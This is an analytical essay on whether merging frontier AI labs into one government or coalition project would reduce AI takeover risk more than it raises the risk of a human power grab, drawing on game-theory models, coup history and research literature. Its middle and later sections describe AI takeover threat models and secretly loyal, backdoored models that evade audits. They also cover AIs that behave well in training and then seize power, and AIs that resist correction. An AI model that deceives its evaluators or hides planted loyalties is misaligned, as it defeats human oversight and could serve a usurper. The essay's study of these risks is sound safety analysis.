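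In Fudenberg and Koh's model, f could be close to zero. Two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and each sees at once when the other stops. A firm continues as long as another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's risk of disaster. If the month would add 2% to profits and carry a 1% risk, the firm continues, and so would a monopolist. Competition changes when firms stop only if a rival's progress makes further development more rewarding. In several specific models of competition, Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals go only a little further than a monopolist.

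This result requires firms to see clearly what each other is doing and trust each other to act rationally. If news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly, both firms may race until disaster. Low trust makes racing to disaster certain, while moderate trust allows either a race or an immediate stop. A merger would solve this problem, but good inspections might also solve it.

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Nobody was offering them such a pause, so they didn't have to act on these statements. But if they are sincere, at least some of the present speed of AI development comes from rivalry.

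Timing may also affect how much risk a merger removes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms pause when their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race when they are far beyond that point. An early merger might therefore remove little risk, because the firms could have paused without it. A late merger would remove more, but leave less time to set up the project.

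### Rules that would do the same job

Certain rules for competing companies would greatly reduce the risk that a single project could remove. Six companies signed a safety accord with the president on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

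Gan's model suggests that the missing limit matters more than the audits. If all three laboratories raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. They would offset some of the improvement by moving more computing power into capability research. A single laboratory that devoted the same 25% to safety would have a risk of about 4%, so f would still be 92%. But if a common rule also held every laboratory to the monopolist's pace, competition would be as safe as a monopoly in this model and f would be zero.

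A voluntary promise by one company would achieve less. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the safest pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, still 24% lower than in the original race. A cautious public project might do about as well if it replaced one of the racers, but adding it as a fourth developer could have a different effect.

Publishing every advance immediately would also end the race in Gan's model, because nobody could get ahead. This supports Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research. But real laboratories would publish late or keep some work secret, and the model leaves out foreign rivals.

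Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay deploying a new system to learn from a rival's experience. A merger would remove this reason to wait. They also find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, and the leading AI companies use much the same methods.

### Would the race move to governments?

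An American project might still be in a race with China. *Racing to the precipice* suggests comparing that race with the present one between American companies by the size of the leader's lead, because a leader that refuses to lose can slow down for safety only until its lead is gone.

All the figures below are invented. Suppose a developer that takes no extra care has a 30% chance of causing an AI takeover, and each month of extra safety work removes a twelfth of this risk. If the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and spends that month on safety, the risk falls to 27.5%. After a merger, the lead that matters is the one over China.

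| Lead over China after the merger | f if the project spends all of it on safety | f if the project spends half |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 73% | 32% |
| 6 months | 45% | 18% |
| 3 months | 18% | 5% |
| 1 month | 0% | −5% |

Supporters of a merger expect a longer lead, while critics expect a Chinese merger to shorten it. In the table, if the lead shrank from nine months to three, f would fall by three quarters but still be positive. A merger makes takeover more likely only if the project spends less time on safety than the leading company would have.

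How China would respond to a merger depends partly on what its government wants. *Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so China would race with or without a merger.

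Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, reject this picture because the winner of a race could lose control of its AI, face a preventive attack, or be unable to dominate the loser. If these risks reduced the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2.5 (an invented figure), each country would hold back if it trusted the other to hold back, and race if it didn't. An American project could then start a race by convincing China that one had already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they doubt that China is such an opponent.

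Other work is more pessimistic. In RAND's mathematical model of competition to build AGI, incentives still favour acceleration, though RAND warns that the model doesn't capture the race's full complexity. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from the observation that the United States and China are increasing their investment even though both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, whereas investors facing that much uncertainty would normally wait. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, and presents it as the standard answer to why nobody stops.

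Much of this disagreement is about China's present aims. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warned the United States against provoking it. American rhetoric has been less restrained. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

If China is holding back on frontier AI, a merger could go very well or very badly. The American lead would be safer for as long as China kept holding back, but the Chinese government would still have chips, money and researchers that it could move into frontier AI. If China is already going as fast as it can, a merger could do little to speed it up. That situation is less favorable, but it weakens the main objection to a merger, which is that it would provoke China into racing.

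China's distance from the frontier matters as much as its aims. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates an eight-month American lead, which would give a project useful time if it could keep the whole lead. Comparisons of released models can be misleading, however, because the relevant gap is between the best systems inside the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

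Secrecy could also make a pause harder to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model, in which rivals stop more reliably when each can quickly see what the other has done, may apply to the United States and China. Chinese officials can learn something about American companies from the models they release and the research they publish. A secret government project would be harder to watch, so China might not believe that it had paused. Inspections would help, but they would have to work quickly. In the model, moderately better monitoring can make things worse, because each side is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

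### What the Manhattan Project can show

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The original Manhattan Project comes closest to testing whether a government monopoly slows down when it can safely do so.

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and continued it after that threat was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. The war with Japan gave the American government another reason to continue, so this isn't a clean test. It does suggest that a large project can continue after the reason for its haste is gone, and that the last column of the table above is more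 realistic than the middle one.

The Soviet response is also discouraging. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union its bomb designs. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly after four years. But Stalin was responding to a weapon that had destroyed a city, so his response is weak evidence of how China would react to a merger of AI companies.

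There is no historical case to compare against either, because nobody knows whether several competing American bomb programmes would have been less careful than one. Two experts quoted by Gibbons argue that nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful AI model, which anyone can use and improve. A bomb project could keep its finished product in a guarded building, but an AI project that sold access to its models would also have to worry about what happened after it released them.

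### Have companies cut corners or raised standards?

OpenAI's treatment of its alignment team provides some evidence of a race to the bottom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the company planned to build an AI that could do alignment research, and promised the team responsible 20% of the computing power it had secured. The company reportedly never kept this promise, and in 2024 it disbanded the team. This fits the models well, since computing power that doesn't go to safety can go to improving the next product. But competition may not have been the cause, since a monopolist's managers might also prefer visible progress to slow research on a future danger.

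It also concerns research budgets, while the models make a more specific prediction about testing. If they are right, a company will test its systems for longer when it is well ahead and cut the tests short when a rival is about to release something. Outsiders could check this if companies published the start and end dates of their tests, which a government could easily require.

There is some evidence in the other direction. The companies that signed the accord in September have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and customers or regulators could punish a company that fell behind them. But this is mostly cooperation, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise concerns under competition law. If companies raise their standards by agreement, their progress is weak evidence that rivalry itself makes them safer.

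Companies' support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. It could show that they care about safety, but Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may also support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. His explanation suggests that f is above zero in an unregulated race, since competition makes companies less careful than they would like to be, but also that rules could remove much of the risk that a merger would.

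### When f is large, small or negative

For f to be large, extra months have to produce useful knowledge about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that extra months may not do this. Alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and increasingly need them as assistants, so slowing AI down might slow alignment research as well. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither Gan's laboratories nor a monopolist would slow down, because delay would only lengthen the time they spent with dangerous systems. A project would do best to build a model good enough to help with alignment, then stop and put most of its computing power into that work, which would gain it much more than merely holding back.

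A large f also requires the project to have no close rival, either because it includes every country that could build frontier AI or because it has a long and secure lead. An international project that includes both the United States and China meets this condition if inspectors can find secret work. A coalition of democracies or an American project meets it only while China is well behind. The alternative to the project also has to be a race, because if it were development under enforced speed limits, f would be small even for an excellent project.

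The share would also be small if alignment were so hard that a year of extra work barely helped. It could even be negative if the government used the merged laboratories' chips to go faster, or if China caught up so much that the project had less time than the leading company has today. Rendall and colleagues mention the subtler danger that apparent success in aligning AGI could make everyone complacent. A monopolist would have no competitors with a reason to expose its mistakes.

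A merger could still be useful even if China might respond strongly. Suppose the project is equally likely to keep a nine-month lead or to have it cut to two weeks. If the project spends its whole lead on safety, the earlier example gives an average f of 34%. If the project also adds 5 percentage points of seizure risk, and a seizure is as bad as a takeover, it breaks even at a takeover risk of about 15%. If it spends only half its lead, the average f falls to 12.5% and the break-even risk rises to 40%. Critics who argue that a merger would remove little risk should therefore pay as much attention to whether an American government would really slow down as to what China would do.

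## How much would one project add to the risk of a human seizure of power?

A project that slowed down for safety would still have the strongest AI in the world, and the few people in charge of it might use it to take power. But the head of a private laboratory might do the same, and so might a president who buys AI from several companies. The added seizure risk, a, is therefore the risk with a merger minus the risk without one.

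Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three developments that could let a small group take over even an established democracy. AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, someone could make AI secretly loyal to themselves, or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is much greater with a single project, but still serious with several companies of similar ability.

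### Rulers who need fewer people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and its two most senior officials left their jobs rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but public anger helped force Nixon from office. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that AI officials would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used them against its opponents.

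Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The manufacturer has trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority, so they carry out some illegal orders. In another example, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential instructions first and makes only minimal legal checks.

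Most of this could happen without a merger. Armies have reason to automate whether they have one supplier or several, and a president can demand obedience from any supplier. A merger would mainly make it harder for suppliers to refuse. A company that sells AI to the army can write limits into the contract, which the government can't change alone. The army can also split its orders among several companies so that no single supplier controls enough robots for a coup. If the government owns the only project, the buyer and the seller both answer to the president.

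Competing laboratories are already replacing their own staff with AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and that in August 2026 they led 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

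Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about AI takeover, but a chief executive could also misuse AI more easily in a laboratory where people see very little of what it does. By the time anyone creates a single project, competing laboratories may have automated so much of their work that few employees are left who could expose a plot. The seizure risk without the project would then be higher, and *a* would be lower. Pistillo and colleagues think competition speeds up this automation, because human reviewers slow a company down. A project without rivals could keep more reviewers, although nothing would force it to.

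### AI with hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its users, operators or auditors knowing. Its summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, mentions a mild case that may have been an accident. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

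Davidson and colleagues worry most about the period after AI takes over AI research. A chief executive could then order the AI systems doing the research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, without involving any employees. That generation would instill the same loyalty in its successors, some of which might eventually design or control weapons. An army that carefully tested its robots before buying them might still not detect the loyalty, because the AI would be trying to pass the tests.

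Rival companies offer some protection against secretly loyal AIs. Dave Banerjee suggests in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that a government could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have them check one another's work. One person is unlikely to have corrupted all three companies, so if one model is secretly loyal, checks by the other two should reveal it. These checks work less well against misalignment, which may affect every company's models in similar ways.

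Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three companies has an independent 5% chance of producing AI with a secret loyalty, and that two honest models always expose a dishonest one. A coup then requires at least two companies to produce disloyal AI. The chance of that is only 0.7%, and even then the two AIs would probably be loyal to different people. A merged project with the same 5% chance and nobody to check it would add about 4.3 points of seizure risk. But if the army uses all three companies' AI without cross-checking, and one disloyal supplier is enough for a coup, the risk is 14.3%, and a merger lowers it to 5%. Rival companies reduce seizure risk only if governments use them to check one another. Kwon and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy AI from several companies and to get the tools for testing each AI from someone other than its supplier.

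Cross-checking would also fail if one company pulled far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not, because nobody could then check the leader properly, with or without a merger. He is more hopeful about other defences. Only about 25 political leaders and executives are plausible beneficiaries of a secretly loyal AI, or up to 2,000 people counting everyone with access to the training systems. Testers could look for signs of loyalty to each of them. They could also search the instructions that people give to AI researchers, since somebody has to ask for the loyalty. A single project could use these methods too, but its testers might work for the most likely beneficiaries.

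### A few people with the best AI

Someone with private use of far better AI than anyone else's could hack into an army's robots, or have automated factories build new weapons, without having to build a secret loyalty into any AI system. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, which makes it hard to hide, but AI could make it faster and easier to hide. A president might be able to seize power without weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe one who uses superhuman political advice to win landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers.

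Access could narrow without a merger if costs rise or one company takes the lead in automating AI research. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them, and executives can demand versions without the usual restrictions. But Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, which helps followers catch up. Hadshar (2025) adds in *Extreme power concentration* that an intelligence explosion might fizzle out or never happen.

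A merger removes the companies that would have been close behind the leader. How much this adds to the risk of a seizure of power depends on how close they would have stayed. Today, rivals three months behind have AI nearly good enough to notice and resist whatever the leader attempts. In a fast intelligence explosion, three months might put them too far behind to do so. The risk would then be high with or without a merger, and a merger might not add much to it.

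A single project would also change who could seize power. Hadshar warns that tighter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. A government project goes further than oversight because it takes the technology from several chief executives and gives it to people who already command an army.

### What the history of coups can show

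Davidson and colleagues cite Powell and Thyne's count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other members of the elite took power by force or the threat of it. If there were about 140 independent countries in an average year, the average chance of a successful coup was roughly 2% per country per year. That average is a very poor guide to the United States or Britain, because coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy, and almost never in mature democracies.

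Some coups have succeeded with very few people. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 overthrew the government of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. For so few people to succeed, the rest of the army has to stand aside, perhaps because it fears bloodshed or thinks the plotters have already won. Someone planning a coup with AI might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army, and could use hacking or false reports to keep the rest from intervening.

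More often, elected leaders dismantle democratic limits from within, as has happened in fairly mature democracies, including Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. This doesn't always last, since Polish voters removed the party responsible from government in 2023. A human seizure of power, as meant here, has to be irreversible, so most of the cases in these records would not count.

Nobody can properly count the secret state programmes that escaped oversight, because the best-hidden ones are missing from any list. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and still kept its purpose from most of Congress, but in 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed secret American surveillance programmes. A project that needed only a few dozen people would have far fewer potential leakers.

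These records can make a coup in a mature democracy look too unlikely, because such countries have been safe largely thanks to soldiers who stayed loyal to democracy and expected others to. They can also make a lasting dictatorship look too likely, since most past coups didn't produce one. And they give only the overall frequency of coups, whereas a is the difference in risk between having one AI project and having several. No country has tried either arrangement with AGI. Anyone who puts a at 5 or 10 percentage points is relying on arguments about what AI will change, because nothing in the historical record supports a figure that high for a mature democracy.

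### Would the safeguards still work?

Good design would reduce the risk a project adds, but the safeguards would have to work even after the project's AI became more capable than anything its overseers had.

Davidson and colleagues recommend competing sellers, which would stop the project's leaders from deciding alone who gets good AI, but only while the project supplied the sellers. If the sellers had their own copies of the weights, the project couldn't take those back, but the copies would soon be out of date in an intelligence explosion. Competing sellers also wouldn't protect against secret loyalties, because all their products would descend from the same model and could inherit its loyalties.

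Outside auditors would face a similar problem. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who can only question a model may miss a planted loyalty that a check of its training data would reveal. Outside auditors would therefore need the training data, which the project could withhold on grounds of national security. They would also need AI good enough to analyze that data, and after a merger only the project would have such AI.

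Some checks work even if the auditors are much less capable than the project. For example, auditors can take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and store it in several places. Any later change to the weights changes the fingerprint, which lets the auditors detect tampering. This check can't detect a loyalty that someone planted in the model before training ended.

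Laws could forbid the project from serving a party or politician. Courts and legislatures would have to enforce them, but Barak observes that both have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. The AI itself could refuse illegal orders, but he thinks that relying on this is "doomed to fail". An AI in a secure military facility can't go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it may not realise that its task is part of a power grab. Military users will also push for models that refuse less often. He is probably too pessimistic about the most blatant orders, since an AI would need little context to see that arresting the legislature is wrong, although its operators could tell it that the legislators were staging a coup.

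Barak would rather give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI of their own. An AI inspector could read every document and then have its memory erased, so a government could safely show it more secrets than it would show a person. The idea is promising, but after a merger the inspectors' AI would have to come from the project, unless they kept an older model they already trusted.

Voting rules work only if the voters know what they are voting on. In a fictional scenario, Hadshar describes an oversight council of nine members, three of them from a company called Apex. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers and security systems. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the advisers predict economic collapse and the attempt fails, even though Apex doesn't have a majority. To avoid this, members would need advice from AI that the project didn't build or couldn't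 alter.

Shared physical control depends least on understanding the AI. If several governments hold the keys to a project's models and can shut down its data centres, as MacAskill proposes, they can stop the AI without knowing exactly what it is doing, as long as they suspect something in time. This would work well until the project could build its own chips, hack the shutdown switches or defend its data centres by force. The project would reach that point later than auditors would stop understanding its models.

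Forethought is right that a project's leaders could later drop many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still think removable safeguards are worth having, because many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity came along. A director who never has private access to an unrestricted model may never ask it how to get rid of the president. Cancelling an audit or dismissing a board would also warn others while they might still be strong enough to respond. Most of the benefit would therefore come early, and a government that rushed to create the project and left the safeguards for later would lose most of it.

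### One government or several

A national project relies on courts, a legislature and a press that all operate under the government they are supposed to restrain. A president can't dismiss allied governments, which have their own armies and police. If they also held some of the chips and keys, a coup in Washington would not automatically give the plotters control of the project. This is the best reason to expect a coalition to have a lower value of *a*. Davidson and colleagues would like allies to help oversee even a purely national project.

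The nuclear precedent shows how weak such oversight can be. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 set up a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians to manage work on the bomb. In 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The British could do little because the factories were in the United States. America's partners in an AI coalition would be in the same position if all its data centres were on American soil.

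More members would also give more people, including foreign intelligence services, a chance to plant a secret loyalty in the models. But each member would have a strong reason to look for the others' attempts. A coalition could therefore restore some of the cross-checking that is lost when companies merge, provided that each member had its own technical team and enough computing power to test the models independently. A project that included China would probably have the most suspicious inspectors, although some of its members might not object if another government used AI to repress its own people.

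Whether a coalition raises or lowers seizure risk depends on what it replaces. Several governments with real vetoes would probably be safer than one president with a monopoly, so the added risk *a* could be negative relative to a national project. The coalition would probably still be more dangerous than several companies that governments regulate well and use to check one another.

### Obedient AI would help a usurper

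Making AI more obedient lowers the risk of an AI takeover but also helps a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. Hadshar adds that people who distrust their AI may not dare to use it to seize power, because it might turn against them. A project that solved the control problem would remove that deterrent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the people whose goals an AI shares its "alignment target". If the target is one person or a governing board, everyone else is at risk. In theory, a project could avoid this risk by including everybody whose interests matter in the target. But whoever can retrain the model can change the target, and in a single project that might be a handful of people.

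They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match those of its target now, and dynamically aligned if it goes on matching them when they change. Dynamic alignment protects better against AI takeover, because the target's goals and the AI's can't drift apart. It is also more useful to a usurper, whose plans will change. Similarly, safety researchers want AI that accepts correction, so that people can fix its mistakes, but a new leader could "correct" it to serve a dictatorship. An AI that resisted such changes would be harder to misuse, but much more dangerous if its original goals were wrong.

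This links the share of takeover risk that the project can remove, f, to the seizure risk it adds, a. Suppose better control methods raise f from 30% to 50% but also raise a from 5 points to 10. If a takeover and a seizure are equally bad, the break-even takeover risk rises from 16.7% to 20%, so the project is harder to justify even though it is better at preventing takeovers. Better control methods lower the break-even risk only if they raise f by a larger proportion than they raise a.

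The tradeoff applies mainly to methods that make AI more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many social measures, such as outside risk assessments and legal liability, can reduce both dangers. Less racing can also reduce both, since Forethought notes that guarding against coups takes time and investment, as guarding against takeover does. A merger that ended a race would therefore reduce both dangers a little, not counting the danger added by the monopoly itself. Audits also help with both, since an auditor who looks for hidden goals may find them whether a person planted them or they arose by accident.

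### When the added risk is small or large

The added risk depends most on how close rival developers would have stayed without a merger and on whether anyone outside the project could still stop it. The table combines these two factors using invented figures. I assume that the project removes 30% of the risk of AI takeover and that an AI takeover and a human seizure of power would be equally bad.

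| Without the project | The project's safeguards | Seizure risk without it | Seizure risk with it | a | Break-even takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals stay close and check one another | Weak | 3% | 13% | 10 points | 33.3% |
| Rivals stay close and check one another | Strong | 3% | 6% | 3 points | 10% |
| One company pulls far ahead | Weak | 12% | 13% | 1 point | 3.3% |
| One company pulls far ahead | Strong | 12% | 6% | −6 points | worthwhile at any level |

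The added risk is large if several companies would have stayed within a few months of one another, their governments would have used them as checks, and the project that replaces them is secret and answers to one president. It is larger if the army also buys all its AI from the project. It is near zero if one company would have escaped all control anyway, or if the government could already use the companies' AI as it liked.

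The bottom row is the most attractive for supporters and probably the hardest to achieve. A company is most likely to pull far ahead in a fast intelligence explosion, but a fast explosion would also give a project's overseers the least time before the project outmatched them. Strong safeguards would have to be in place before the explosion began, including some that don't depend on understanding the project's AI, such as foreign control of the data centres. Without them, the third row is more realistic. In that row, the project adds little risk only because the alternative is already so dangerous.

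Critics who rely on the top row also need to show that having several companies at the frontier protects against a seizure of power. It gives little protection if the army buys from only one of them, or if none of them has access to the others' systems. Governments could test some of this now by having rival companies' models audit one another and by publishing how far their armed forces depend on a single supplier.

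## Is a human seizure of power as bad as an AI takeover?

Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing three competing companies with a coalition of democracies lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 15% and raises the chance of a human seizure of power from 6% to 10%. The removable share f is then 25%, and the added seizure risk a is 4 percentage points. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the relative loss, r.

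| r | Gain from fewer takeovers | Loss from more seizures | Net effect | Break-even takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 2 points | +3 points | 8% |
| 1 | 5 points | 4 points | +1 point | 16% |
| 1.5 | 5 points | 6 points | −1 point | 24% |

This project is easier to justify when r is lower, and it stops being worthwhile when r rises above 1.25. Tom Davidson leans towards the view that r is above 1, though it may seem obvious that r is below 1 because a dictator is at least human.

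### Davidson's argument

Davidson argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025; revised version later published by Forethought) that today's AI models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people because of how they are trained. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward models for seeming kind and helpful, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members.

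However, the average person doesn't seize power, and the average AI might not either, so the comparison has to be between the people and the AIs that would. Davidson admits that this could reverse the result, because AIs' values might vary more than people's. As an example with invented figures, suppose that on a scale of how well they would use power, people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 25. If only those below 30 would seize power, the people who seized it would average about 26 and the AIs about 18.

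He then argues that a cut-off like this is misleading. Power is useful for almost any goal, including good ones, so respect for the law and for other people's freedom is mostly what stops someone from seizing it. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach the AI restraint, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to teach it kindness.

Davidson expects anyone who takes over the world to be unusually high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely even in an AI with strange goals. But he notes that many ruthless people act that way for personal gain, and an absolute ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

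Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, which would put r above 1. He also gives a good reason to doubt this. Future models may do most of their later training on automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward productivity instead of kindness. They could learn to value steady progress and dislike anything unnecessary to the task, and might then waste much of the future on efficient but worthless activity. He still expects such an AI to care somewhat about human values.

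### Would the AI really be kinder?

In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He guessed that Davidson's view would hold if developers kept training models mainly on text, with a little feedback on their behaviour. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding models for results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and thought this would make alignment much harder. When Davidson asked whether that changed only the chance of a takeover, Hubinger answered that it also changed how bad the AI's values would be.

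If Hubinger is right, r and takeover risk both depend on how hard alignment is. Harder alignment makes takeover more likely and r lower. Both effects favour a single project, unless alignment is so hard that extra time barely helps. The project is harder to justify if alignment is easy.

Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards until the AI has a chance to take over. We could then learn nothing from its kindness about what it would do with power. Aspiring dictators can pretend in the same way, but we at least know from history what some of them did after taking power.

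Experiments with existing models can't settle this question. One participant in the discussion collected results from laboratory games. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after an opponent defected once. Those models are now old, and the same participant pointed out that they had nothing to gain or lose.

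The belief that human rulers would be better than AI rulers draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. A human dictator would already have many of those values. Davidson replies that the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AIs both learn, so AIs will probably pursue goals that people recognise and mostly approve of.

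An AI can have a goal that people understand but did not intend. A critic in the comments pointed to a system that was meant to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers instead. The critic thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human seizure of power to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Someone else replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. They argued that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with AI.

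It may also be better to consider the AI takeovers that a single project would prevent, rather than the average takeover. A commenter observed that better alignment work matters most in worlds where researchers would otherwise only just fail, and that AIs in those worlds are more likely to keep some human values. A single project that gained a few months for safety would mainly prevent takeovers in those worlds. If these are milder than the average takeover, r is higher than a comparison of averages suggests.

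How bad a seizure would be also depends on who seizes power. A project run by one president might add the risk of a personal dictatorship, while a coalition might add the risk that several governments jointly dominate everyone else, which Forethought considers much less bad. Thieves who stole a model could be worse than either, since they would already have shown that they were willing to break into a company or government. So r can be lower for a coalition than for a secretive national project, even under the same assumptions about human nature.

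### Could a dictator die, reform or bargain?

One reader saw more hope for other people under Stalin than under an AI that wants only to make paperclips, because human rulers have to sleep, want love and approval, can be killed, and may have kinder heirs. The reply was that a ruler with superintelligence might become immortal and have superhuman protection against assassins.

Some of these hopes should lower a rather than r. If people overthrow the ruler, or the regime collapses when he dies, the seizure wasn't irreversible, and an estimate of a should already exclude it. Lowering r for the same reason would count the benefit twice and make the project look safer than it is. A lower r should reflect only what a secure ruler might do willingly, such as having a change of heart, choosing a better successor, or making a bargain that leaves other people part of the world.

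Another commenter thought a ruler might leave most of the universe alone without any bargain, because even very cruel people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. In this scenario, the places the ruler saw every day would be bad, those within easy communication would be somewhat better, and most of the universe could be pretty good. A critic disagreed, arguing that many people have ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler determined to survive as long as physics allows would send machines to turn all reachable matter into stored energy.

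A very low r could give people a reason to welcome a coup. If a seizure were only a tenth as bad as a takeover and reliably prevented one, anyone who put takeover risk above 10% would have such a reason. But a coup wouldn't reliably prevent a takeover, because the plotters would have to give AI great power while hiding its work from most of the people who might have supervised it. That would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over. The plotters might also still be racing against other countries.

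### What counts as a loss

Someone concerned with people alive today would compare deaths and suffering. Suppose an AI takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise makes people's remaining lives 40% less worth living. Suppose also that a dictator would kill 10% of people and make the survivors' lives 40% less worth living. The average loss is 70% from the takeover and 46% from the seizure, so r is about 0.66. If the dictator were so cruel that the survivors' lives became worse than death, with a loss of 120% each, r would be about 1.7. These figures are invented, but they show how much the possibility of sadism can raise r. One commenter argued that extinction could be preferable to rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering.

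Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would count the billions of people alive now as a tiny part of the total. If a dictator terrorised the Earth but left other galaxies to flourish, r would be low on this view but high for the people living under him. Davidson's view could reverse these results. If an AI killed many people while taking over but then used the universe well, r could be below 1 for people alive today and above 1 for the long run.

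A person who values freedom for its own sake might set r close to 1, because ordinary people lose control of their future either way, even if the ruler is kind. Forethought rejects this emphasis in an essay on handing decisions over to AI. It argues that, on several plausible moral views, the quality of decisions matters more than whether people have a democratic say in them, especially when the decisions affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans. One reader added that each person has almost no influence in a very large democracy, so its main advantage over dictatorship is better government. Another objected that states and powerful private actors control today's AI, so a supposed transfer of power to AI could really be a transfer to them.

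In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, much as few people now regret that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy. AIs might also have interests that deserve consideration. The analogy is weaker for a takeover, which is neither gradual nor consensual, but anyone who accepts it has less reason to think that rule by AI is bad in itself, which lowers the estimated loss from a takeover and raises r.

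### If democracy would waste most of the future too

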